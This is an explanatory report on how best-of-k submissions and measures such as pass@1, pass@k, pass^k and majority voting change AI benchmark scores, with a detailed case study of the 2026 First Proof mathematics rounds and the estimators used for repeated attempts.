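# Best-of-k submissions on AI benchmarks: how choosing among several attempts changes reported results

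## What does it mean to score an AI system on the best of several attempts?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a procedure for marking the answers. In a best-of-k submission, an AI system attempts each problem k times, a person or a program picks one of the k answers without knowing how the grader would mark it, and the grader marks only that one. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new system, and researchers and customers use them to compare systems. Most scores are percentages of problems solved. Because a system can give a different answer each time it attempts the same problem, the meaning of that percentage depends on how many attempts it made, who or what chose among them, and whether anyone had seen the marks before the choice was made.

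Here, an attempt is one complete, independent try by a system at a problem. Researchers also call this a "sample", "run" or "trial". The letter k stands for the number of attempts used to compute a score.

### Why the same system gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single early pick can lead to a proof or program that takes a different approach.

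A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but repeated runs can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this variation to rounding and server load. Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore shift the model's probabilities slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly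 tied tokens is more probable.

Agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a code terminal or a web browser, have further sources of variation. A tool may respond differently or more slowly the second time. The harness, which is the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and collects its answers, may also cut off an attempt that runs past a time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The gap comes from configuration, so repeating the runs would not average it away. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

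An AI system's benchmark score can vary between runs even when nothing about the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for agents to resolve. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Some parts of a benchmark can be less stable than others. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times, 15 of its 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

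A score is therefore only an estimate of how reliably a system solves the problems. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses the standard model, in which a fixed system and a fixed grader give each problem an unknown success probability p, and each attempt succeeds independently with that probability. If C of N attempts succeed, C/N estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a problem that the system solves half the time, four attempts leave a standard error of 25 percentage points. Errors on different problems partly cancel in the average, so the score on 500 such problems, with one attempt each, would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Problems that the system nearly always or nearly never solves add less noise, so the figure for real benchmarks should be somewhat lower. The run-to-run standard deviations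 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured are indeed lower, at 0.7 to 1.8 points.

More attempts reduce this error as far as the budget allows. They don't reduce the uncertainty about whether the benchmark's problems resemble problems outside it, which Milletarì and Kundu treat separately.

### Three decisions behind one number

The number of attempts a system makes at each problem, k, depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a product privately writes fifty drafts and returns one of them, the grader receives a single attempt, but the product has used the computation of fifty. A reported k is therefore informative only if the report also states what one attempt contained.

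When a system makes several attempts, a selector must choose among them. The selector may be a vote, a second model that checks the answers, a suite of software tests or a human expert. The answer it chooses for scoring is called the first choice or preferred solution. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) compares several selectors on the same five candidate programs, from taking the first program to choosing by visible tests. The upper limit in this comparison is oracle selection, which uses knowledge of the correct grades to pick a correct candidate whenever there is one. No selector in ordinary use has that knowledge. If a human expert makes the choice, the score reflects the work of the system and the expert together.

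After grading, a developer may also choose which result to publish, having run the whole benchmark several times or tested several versions of a model. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. Publishing only the first runs would put Qwen far ahead on this task, while publishing only the third runs would put Gemini far ahead. Reporting the highest of several noisy scores also overstates the underlying performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

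These last two decisions are easy to confuse because both involve picking the best of something. A selector picks an answer before anyone knows the grade, which can be a legitimate part of how a system works, whereas picking a score afterwards adds nothing to the system. This can happen even when k is 1, since a developer can make one attempt per problem, repeat the whole benchmark ten times and publish only the highest score. Developers also decide which problems count towards the published score. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

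### Five measures from one table

In this invented example, a benchmark has five problems with numerical answers, and a system attempts each one four times. A checking model then picks one of the four answers to each problem without seeing the answer key.

| Problem | Correct answer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Correct attempts | Checker's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
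| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 of 4 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 11 | 1 of 4 | 30 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 of 4 | 6 |
| E | 41 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 39 | 0 of 4 | 44 |

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems. The success rates here are 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.45, so pass@1 is 45%. Milletarì and Kundu treat this as a central measure of practical performance, since a user wants the task done without having to ask again. A score labeled pass@1 may be estimated from one attempt per problem or from several. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run an agent once per problem and report the fraction solved, and that papers too rarely state the number of runs. In the table, a single run would have scored 40% if it were attempt 1, 2 or 3, and 60% if it were attempt 4.

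Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, even if no one can tell which. Problems A to D each have at least one correct attempt, so pass@4 is four out of five, or 80%. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown in practice, researchers usually make more than k attempts and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct attempt.

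Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts are correct. Only problem A was solved on all four attempts, so pass^4 is 20%. If the chance of success on each attempt is a known p, pass^k is pᵏ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials. The same agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

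Consensus@k, also written cons@k or maj@k, is the score when the most common answer among the k attempts is submitted to the grader. In the table, the most common answers are 12, 7, 15, 6 and 40. Only the first two are right, so consensus@4 is 40%, which is lower than pass@1. Voting raised the score on problem B from 0.75 to a full point, but it lowered the scores on C and D from a quarter point to zero because the system's usual answer to each is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a plurality vote is itself a selection rule, so when a correct candidate loses the vote, the failure is in selection, not generation. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as numbers can. Two proofs of the same theorem almost never match unless someone first reduces them to a shared conclusion.

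A best-of-k submission sends the grader only the checking model's top choice for each problem. The checking model picked 12, 7, 30, 6 and 44, which are correct for A, B and C, so the best-of-4 score is 60%. This score can't be calculated from p and k alone, because it also depends on how well the checking model chooses. A different checking model might have missed the only correct answer to C, or found the one to D.

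The same attempts have thus produced scores of 45%, 80%, 20%, 40% and 60%. Pass^k and pass@k are the lower and upper limits for any selector that submits one of the k answers to each problem, because every such selector is right when all k attempts are correct and wrong when none is. In the table, those limits are 20% and 80%.

The selection gap is the difference between pass@k and the score of the first choice, here 20 percentage points. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* uses a closely related quantity, the oracle gap, which is measured from any chosen reference answer. It calls a problem recoverable when the reference answer is wrong but another candidate is right. With the checker's picks as the reference answers, only problem D is recoverable. Problem E has no correct attempt, so a better checker would not help.

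### Two senses of "best of k"

The system's "best of 4" score on this table could fairly be either 60% or 80%. It is 60% if "best" means the answer that the system or its makers chose, and 80% if it means the best answer in hindsight, with the grades already known.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) discuss both senses in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They note that pass@k can be read as the result for the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the tests chooses the sample. They also consider a programmer using autocomplete, who has no such tests and wants to see one suggestion instead of a hundred. The software must then choose a single sample some other way, such as by the average probability the model assigned to the sample's tokens.

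In this report, a "best-of-k submission" is one answer chosen from k attempts without knowing the grader's verdict, and only that answer is scored. "Pass@k" refers to the result when the choice is made after grading. Published work does not keep to this usage, so a reader who sees an unexplained "best of 10" elsewhere has to find out whether the answer was chosen before or after grading.

### Where the measures came from

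Pass@k comes from code generation, where a computer can check an answer by running it. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a paper on turning pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary words, into working C++. *SPoC* called its measure "success rate at B" and defined it somewhat differently. The system had a budget of B trials, and in each trial it could compile one candidate program and run it on public tests. At the end it had to output a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The trials were not independent samples, because the basic search tried candidate programs in order from most to least probable. In present terms, this was close to a best-of-k submission with the public tests as selector.

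Chen and colleagues describe a simpler version. The system generates k samples per problem, and the problem counts as solved if any sample passes the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. The same tests both select a program and grade it, so the system no longer has to commit to one program before the final check. They applied the measure to HumanEval, their new set of 164 hand-written programming problems, and supplied the estimator that later work on pass@k commonly uses.

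Three years later, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, which tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Across trials of the same task, only the wording of the conversation varies, because both models sample their messages afresh while the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour stay the same. Yao and colleagues regarded pass@k as suited to discovering solutions where good verification exists, and intended pass^k for work that has to go right with every customer. The two measures are equal at k = 1, and τ-bench uses that value as its main score for comparing agents.

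## How did the submission rules shape the results on First Proof?

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have already proved but not published. A group of research mathematicians ran three rounds in 2026, each with ten new problems. Each solution is a complete written proof, so a program can't check it against an answer key, and voting among several attempts rarely works. Choosing the better of two attempts therefore takes much of the work of grading them.

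In the February round, participants ran their own systems and decided how many attempts to make and which to show. In the June and October rounds, the organisers ran every system themselves and had experts grade the output.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human choice among attempts | Left to participants | None | None |
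| Eligible models | Any, including unreleased ones | Publicly available ones | Publicly available ones |
| Maximum length of the human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees, blind | About 30 referees, blind |
| Treatment of a wrong proof | No formal mark | Counts as a failure | Can score below zero |

### February: participants ran their own systems

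*First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the series, posed ten questions from its eleven authors' own research. The authors released the questions on 5 February and withheld the answers until 11:59 pm Pacific time on 13 February. On their website, they asked for proofs that a system had produced autonomously, with no mathematical ideas from humans. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this round as an informal experiment in which the organisers neither enforced rules for participants nor graded the solutions.

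OpenAI posted ten proof attempts one minute after the deadline. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), they came from an internal model that was still in training, so the company tried the problems on successive versions. OpenAI researcher James Lee recalled that the model first solved problems 9 and 10 and later, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

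The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or identify the problems for which someone chose among them, so readers can't work out how often the model would have solved a problem on a single try. The effect of repeated attempts is also hard to separate from the effect of further training, since a later attempt could come from a better model.

OpenAI at first believed that six of its proofs were likely correct, but it withdrew the one for problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left five with a high chance of being correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and several others still under review. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

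### Two versions of Aletheia

Google DeepMind's entry is easier to reconstruct because its team published the results of both attempts at each problem. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes running two versions of Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research. Version A used the base model of Gemini 3 Deep Think as of February 2026, and version B used a Gemini base model from January.

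Each attempt included a lot of checking. Within Aletheia, one component generates proofs and another has to approve them. The team then had Gemini 3 Deep Think review each output under a fixed prompt, with instructions to reject a wrong proof and rewrite a fixable one. No human edited the mathematics or asked the agent a follow-up question. Attempts also differed greatly in how much computation they used. On problem 7, which a 2023 book had listed as open, Aletheia used about ten times as much computation as the team had previously seen it use on a problem.

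The team chose one "preferred solution" for each problem that Aletheia answered. The table combines the team's final assessment of both versions with the choices listed in the paper's appendix.

| Problem | Version A | Version B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | A |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question | A |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | B |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts | B |
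| 9 | Correct | Correct | A variant of A |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | B |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No solution | No solution | None |
| **Correct out of 10** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

Picking a version at random for each problem would have given 4.5 correct answers on average, and using version B throughout would have given 5. The preferred solutions were correct on 6, every problem that either version solved, so the selection gap was zero.

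The versions differed in correctness on only three problems (5, 7 and 8), and the preferred solution was the correct one each time. Choosing at random would get all three right with probability (1/2)³, or one time in eight. The result is therefore consistent with the team being able to reliably tell good proofs from bad ones, but is only weak evidence of it.

One of those three successes is disputed. Two of the seven experts who assessed version B's proof for problem 8 considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues found that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what counts as "publishable after minor revisions", the standard the team had adopted. Under a stricter reading of that standard, version B would have 4 correct answers, the random choice would average 4, and the preferred solutions would have 5.

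Feng and colleagues read the rules as allowing participants to use human expertise to select the best of several attempts. They thought this offered a potentially huge advantage that seemed "orthogonal to the evaluation of AI capability", and they admitted that their own designation drew on their expertise. Human selection was more fine-grained for one solution to problem 10, which two of the authors obtained from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think by sampling outputs and joining the best ones together. The team didn't regard this solution as strictly autonomous and reported it separately.

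### Did the choice come before the grading?

According to the appendix, the Aletheia team chose between its solutions after a first round of expert opinions but before the final assessment. If it had chosen after grading, Aletheia's 6 would be a pass@2 score. The team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 pm on 13 February, 52 minutes before the official answers came out, with a table that marked a "first choice" for each problem. The table also recorded what the team believed about each proof at the time, and some of those beliefs turned out to be wrong.

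The team had no real choice to make on problem 5, because version A's proof was the only one anyone had read. The team didn't run version B on problems 2, 5 and 9 until the evening of the deadline, and it left the outputs unread. For problems 2 and 9, it already had a second output from a variant of version A that spent more computation on generating proofs, and it wanted to keep to two attempts. The team's judgment therefore affected the result on only two problems, 7 and 8, and choosing at random between two attempts on each would get both right one time in four.

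Neither choice was based on a confident verdict. On problem 7, the team was sure that version A's proof was wrong and guessed that version B's was wrong too. Version B's proof, which turned out to be correct, had arrived late, few people at the company had the expertise to check it, and earlier proofs of similar complexity had made the team cautious. On problem 8, three experts had approved each proof before the deadline, and the paper doesn't explain why the team preferred version B's.

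On problem 10, a mistaken assessment seems to have determined the first choice. One expert's opinion reached the lead author in garbled form, so the table listed version A's proof as incorrect, and version B's became the first choice. Both proofs were correct, so the mistake did not lead to an incorrect first choice, but the experts later judged version A's to be the better solution.

Aletheia's score of 6 comes from a best-of-two submission in which human experts chose between the attempts, but the selection and the grading were not independent. The team organised both the early appraisals and the final assessment, and some of the assessors were partly affiliated with Google. On problem 8, the final seven opinions appear to include the three that specialists gave before the deadline.

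*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) provides some outside support for the verdicts on problem 7. It used the two Aletheia proofs to test an automatic proof checker, treating version A's as invalid and version B's as valid. Version A's text contains two arguments, the second of which relies on a hidden fatal error in the first. GPT-5.4, the model behind the checker, had trouble stating a precise refutation. The researchers cut the text down to the first argument and added an assumption that specialists normally leave unstated, to keep side issues out of the check. Choosing correctly between the two proofs was evidently hard for a machine as well.

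### Four blanks and ten proofs

Aletheia submitted nothing on problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. In most of these runs it reported finding no solution or ran out of time. Version B produced a proof for problem 3, but the automatic review rejected it. Feng and colleagues deliberately built this filtering into the agent. They suspect that many mathematicians, who have little time to check proofs, would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy.

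The filter let some wrong proofs through. Versions A and B each submitted six proofs, of which four of A's and five of B's were correct. OpenAI published a proof attempt for all ten problems. In a count of solved problems out of ten, a blank and a wrong proof are worth the same, so Aletheia gained nothing in February by leaving problems blank, although a mathematician reading the submissions would have noticed the difference.

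### June: one run under the organisers' control

For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues, the organisers, stopped relying on participants' accounts of what they had done. They required each entry to be a program that calls publicly available models, and they ran it on a server they controlled. Each program received the ten problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs. No further interaction was allowed, so the people who entered a program could not compare several finished proofs and submit the most convincing one.

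The organisers set no limit on tokens, so a system could make any number of attempts before returning an answer. The three academic entrants were harnesses that called a model many times per problem, while OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs, with two or three reading each one. They knew each system only by an animal name. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection, and the editors turned their recommendations into one verdict. The first two categories count as a pass. The February experts had disagreed about what "minor" meant, and the organisers now told referees that a revision to fix a gap or an error was minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could make it without anyone needing to check the result.

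| System | Main model | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186, excluding problem 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014, estimated |

ProofCouncil probably missed a seventh pass because of a technical fault. On problem 6, errors from OpenAI's servers outlasted the harness's time limit, so the harness produced no proof. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top rating. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly relies on, had earned that rating, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. In the February round, a participant could have restarted the program.

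ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself got a second start on problem 6. A footnote in the report attributes its proof to "a separate retry" without giving the reason. Restarting a failed call before grading is different from choosing among finished proofs, but the retry still put the two systems on unequal terms on the one problem ProofCouncil failed to answer. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, leaves problem 6 out of the comparison and reports 6 passes for ProofCouncil and 4 for ChatGPT on the other nine. The official totals of 6 and 5 make the harness look less useful.

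Momus may have been worse affected. Its developers reported signs that a timeout or a conflict between parallel processes had corrupted at least four calls. With only one run per system, there is no way to tell how much the fault contributed to its low score.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven correct answers for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT. The counts are ranges because some proofs fell close to the line between minor and major revisions.

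Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people involved in the UCLA harness, warns against reading this as a 70% score for any one system. Scoring seven would have required choosing among the four systems' proofs with the referees' verdicts already known, which is called oracle selection. The same caution applies to the February results, in which OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists of likely correct proofs together covered eight problems.

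### October: wrong proofs cost points

The third round kept the single run and the 24-hour limit. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the round's web page, specifies one attempt per question, with referees scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This time the correctness score could be negative. When First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October, it explained that this was to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one.

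The scoring scale runs from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* notes that a blank scored zero, as did a partial result that the system acknowledged as partial. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the referees' average score for each proof and gives the organisers' threshold for a correct proof as 0.5.

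| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, used directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one is penalized with a score of −1, and a system estimates that its proof is correct with probability q. The expected score of submitting it is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is positive only if q is above one half. This is a simplification, because the real scores were averages over referees and could fall anywhere on the scale.

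The same rule would have spread the February results much further apart. Aletheia's preferred solutions would have scored 6, since the four blanks would have lost no points. Version A alone would have scored 2 and version B 4. OpenAI's ten proofs would have scored 0 if all five doubtful ones were wrong, and more if some were correct.

The numbers of correct proofs in the October table don't reflect the penalty, however, because a blank and a badly wrong proof both score below 0.5 and count the same. Every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors, and its total cost was about $2,000.

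On a problem about geodesic boundaries, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 in a single query, while ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, scored below the threshold. Together, the systems solved all ten problems, but none did so alone. ProofCouncil gave two more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

First Proof states in its October announcement that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round. Its October score of 9 implies a June score of 7, but the June report lists only 6 passes. Counting problem 6, the one lost in June, as solved would reconcile the two figures, though the organisers don't say in the announcement that they did this.

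### A developer's own count on the same problems

Results from outside the official rounds show how much the total can change under other rules. Ansatz, a later harness from UCLA, shares many developers with the UCLA system that passed five problems in June. It keeps a lasting record of accepted claims and failed approaches so that a search can stop and resume. Jiang and colleagues tried it on the June and October problems and counted the solved problems themselves.

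The Ansatz team recorded a pass on all ten June problems. For nine, Ansatz's own verifier, a language model, accepted a proof of the full statement. For the tenth, on sums of weighted coin flips, the team counted a partial result as a pass. The referees in June had not passed any system on three of the ten problems.

Counting the partial result is less generous than it sounds, because the mathematicians who contributed the problem had not fully solved it either. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Their proof covers values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that the full range may be as hard as a famous open conjecture. ProofCouncil also gave an incomplete answer in June, and the referees passed it because its mathematics was correct and new. But in that case, independent experts read the answer before awarding the pass.

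The grading by a language model raises a bigger doubt, because the count can depend on the checker. In one of the team's experiments, a variant of Ansatz had no separate verifier. The components that wrote the proofs also reviewed them, and they rejected 3 of 831 submitted claims. A fresh verifier then examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, or about 10%. This second check lowered the variant's total from seven problems to six. The team had not drawn all 206 claims at random, so the 10% figure is not an error rate for the whole set. The full system used a separate verifier, but this was also a language model.

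A model can also be wrong about what other mathematicians have proved. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered problem 4 by citing a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The referees found no such theorem in the cited paper. In their October count, Jiang and colleagues accepted proofs that rest on cited published theorems. Such a proof may be correct, but someone has to check that the theorem exists and applies.

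On the October problems, Ansatz's verifier accepted proofs for nine out of ten, the same nine on which ProofCouncil reached the referees' threshold. This agreement is some evidence that the verifier is reliable. So is the fact that it accepted no proof for the tenth problem, even though that search was the longest, at about 83 million tokens. But this evidence doesn't establish that the nine proofs are correct, and no expert had graded any of them.

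The Ansatz team could also extend a search after seeing how it had gone, whereas official entrants had to set their stopping rules in advance. On two of the October problems, the team let the search run past its original time limit. The extra time itself may not have been decisive, since even the longest recorded search took about nine hours, well within the 24 that the organisers allowed. Jiang and colleagues say their October count and the referees' scores are not comparable.

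### Why the rounds cannot be pooled

Aletheia in February and ProofCouncil in June both scored 6 out of 10. Aletheia made two attempts per problem, experts chose between them, and its own team arranged the assessment. ProofCouncil had a single run, in which it lost one problem to a server fault, and its referees didn't know which system's work they were reading. An average of the two scores would not describe either system's performance under any rules actually used.

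The problems changed as well. Before the June round, contributors tested their questions on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these solved any of the ten problems the organisers used. The February questions had been tested on the older ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Testing on newer models can select problems that are harder for AI systems, even if mathematicians would find them no more difficult.

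The June and October rounds are the most comparable, since the organisers ran and graded both, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining them into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring had changed. The pass mark in June was a verdict of minor revisions or better, and in October it was an average score of 0.5.

Ten problems is also a small sample. If each set were drawn at random from a large pool of similar problems, a system's score would have a standard error of about 1.5 problems, and the difference between two rounds would have a standard error of about 2. Chance in the selection of problems could therefore explain OpenAI's rise from 5 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to 7 with GPT-6 Astra. The rise could equally understate the improvement, since the October problems allowed human proofs to be 50% longer and may have been harder. Because First Proof gave each system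 only one run per round, its results don't show how much a system's score would change if it tried the same ten problems again.

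## How much does a score rise as the number of attempts grows?

In the February round of First Proof, either version of Aletheia alone solved 4 or 5 of the ten problems, and counting both attempts raised the total to 6. Two attempts at ten problems are too few to show how much the score would keep rising with more attempts. Benchmarks that a computer can grade are better for measuring this, because researchers can repeat every problem hundreds or thousands of times.

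### From one problem to a whole benchmark

For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k fail. With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and a hundred make it nearly certain. With p = 0.001, ten attempts give a 1% chance and a hundred give less than 10%.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over its problems, and it can't be calculated from pass@1 alone. The three invented benchmarks below all have a pass@1 of 50%.

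| How difficulty varies | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has p = 0.5 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Half the problems have p = 1, half have p = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. For k of 2 or more, the curve of (1 − p)ᵏ against p bends upwards, so a problem that is harder than average raises the failure rate by more than an equally easier one lowers it. Any spread in difficulty therefore lowers pass@k. If pass@1 is m, pass@k can lie anywhere from m to 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, and finding where it lies requires repeated attempts at the same problems.

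### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Chen and colleagues warned that making exactly k attempts at each problem and counting the problems with at least one success can give a high-variance estimate of pass@k. For Codex, they instead made n = 200 attempts per problem and used them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

Their estimator works by counting groups. Suppose that c of the n attempts at a problem are correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n attempts. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is the share of groups with at least one correct attempt:

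1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 3 of 10 attempts are correct (n = 10, c = 3), there are 252 possible groups of five attempts (k = 5), and 21 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

A simple but flawed shortcut is to estimate p by c/n and put it into the formula for pass@k, which here gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the pool of ten and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failure can therefore appear several times in one group, whereas five real attempts would each be new.

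If the true p is 0.3, the shortcut's 0.832 is correct and the 0.917 is too high. But c varies when the experiment is repeated, and will sometimes be 1 and sometimes 5. Over many repetitions with p = 0.3, the shortcut averages only 0.760, while the group-counting estimate averages 0.832, the true value. Statisticians call an estimator unbiased when its average equals the true value.

The bias shrinks as n grows, so if two systems are equally good, the one with more attempts in its pool would seem better. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

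According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. The paper also warns against using the number of test cases for one program as n, because a program that passes three of ten tests is still only one attempt.

The second condition concerns variance. When n equals k, there is only one group of k attempts, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. In the example with p = 0.3 and k = 5, the standard error for one problem is 37 percentage points with five attempts and 21 with ten. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, the standard error of the overall score would be 3.7 and 2.1 points. A pass@k score based on only k attempts per problem is therefore unbiased, but it is the noisiest figure the data could give.

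Since 2025, several researchers have proposed Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution for p and update it with the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests using the updated distribution to put error bars on pass@k. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, three successes in ten attempts give a 95% interval for p from 0.11 to 0.61. The interval for pass@5 is 0.44 to 0.99, so ten attempts give only a rough estimate for one problem. For a whole benchmark, the method needs a hierarchical model, with one layer for the system's average ability and another for the individual problems.

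Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend that pass@k no longer be used to rank models. Instead, they estimate each model's success rate with an interval around it, and advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The method also handles partial credit. With a uniform prior, it ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy.

Hariri and colleagues tested their method on eleven models, with 80 attempts at each problem in four sets of competition mathematics. On the HMMT set, their method needed about 44 attempts on average to settle on the final ranking, and pass@k needed about 70. On BrUMO the figures were 27 and 49. They defined the final ranking as the order of average accuracy over all 80 attempts, so the experiment shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the best pass@1, but not that it is a poor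 measure of what a system can solve in k attempts, which may put the models in a different order.

### What repeated sampling has achieved

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known large experiment on repeated attempts. Two Llama 3 models had up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The models are old now, but few later experiments have used as many attempts per problem.

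On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If every issue had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them. The 44% still unsolved after 250 attempts shows how much the issues varied in difficulty.

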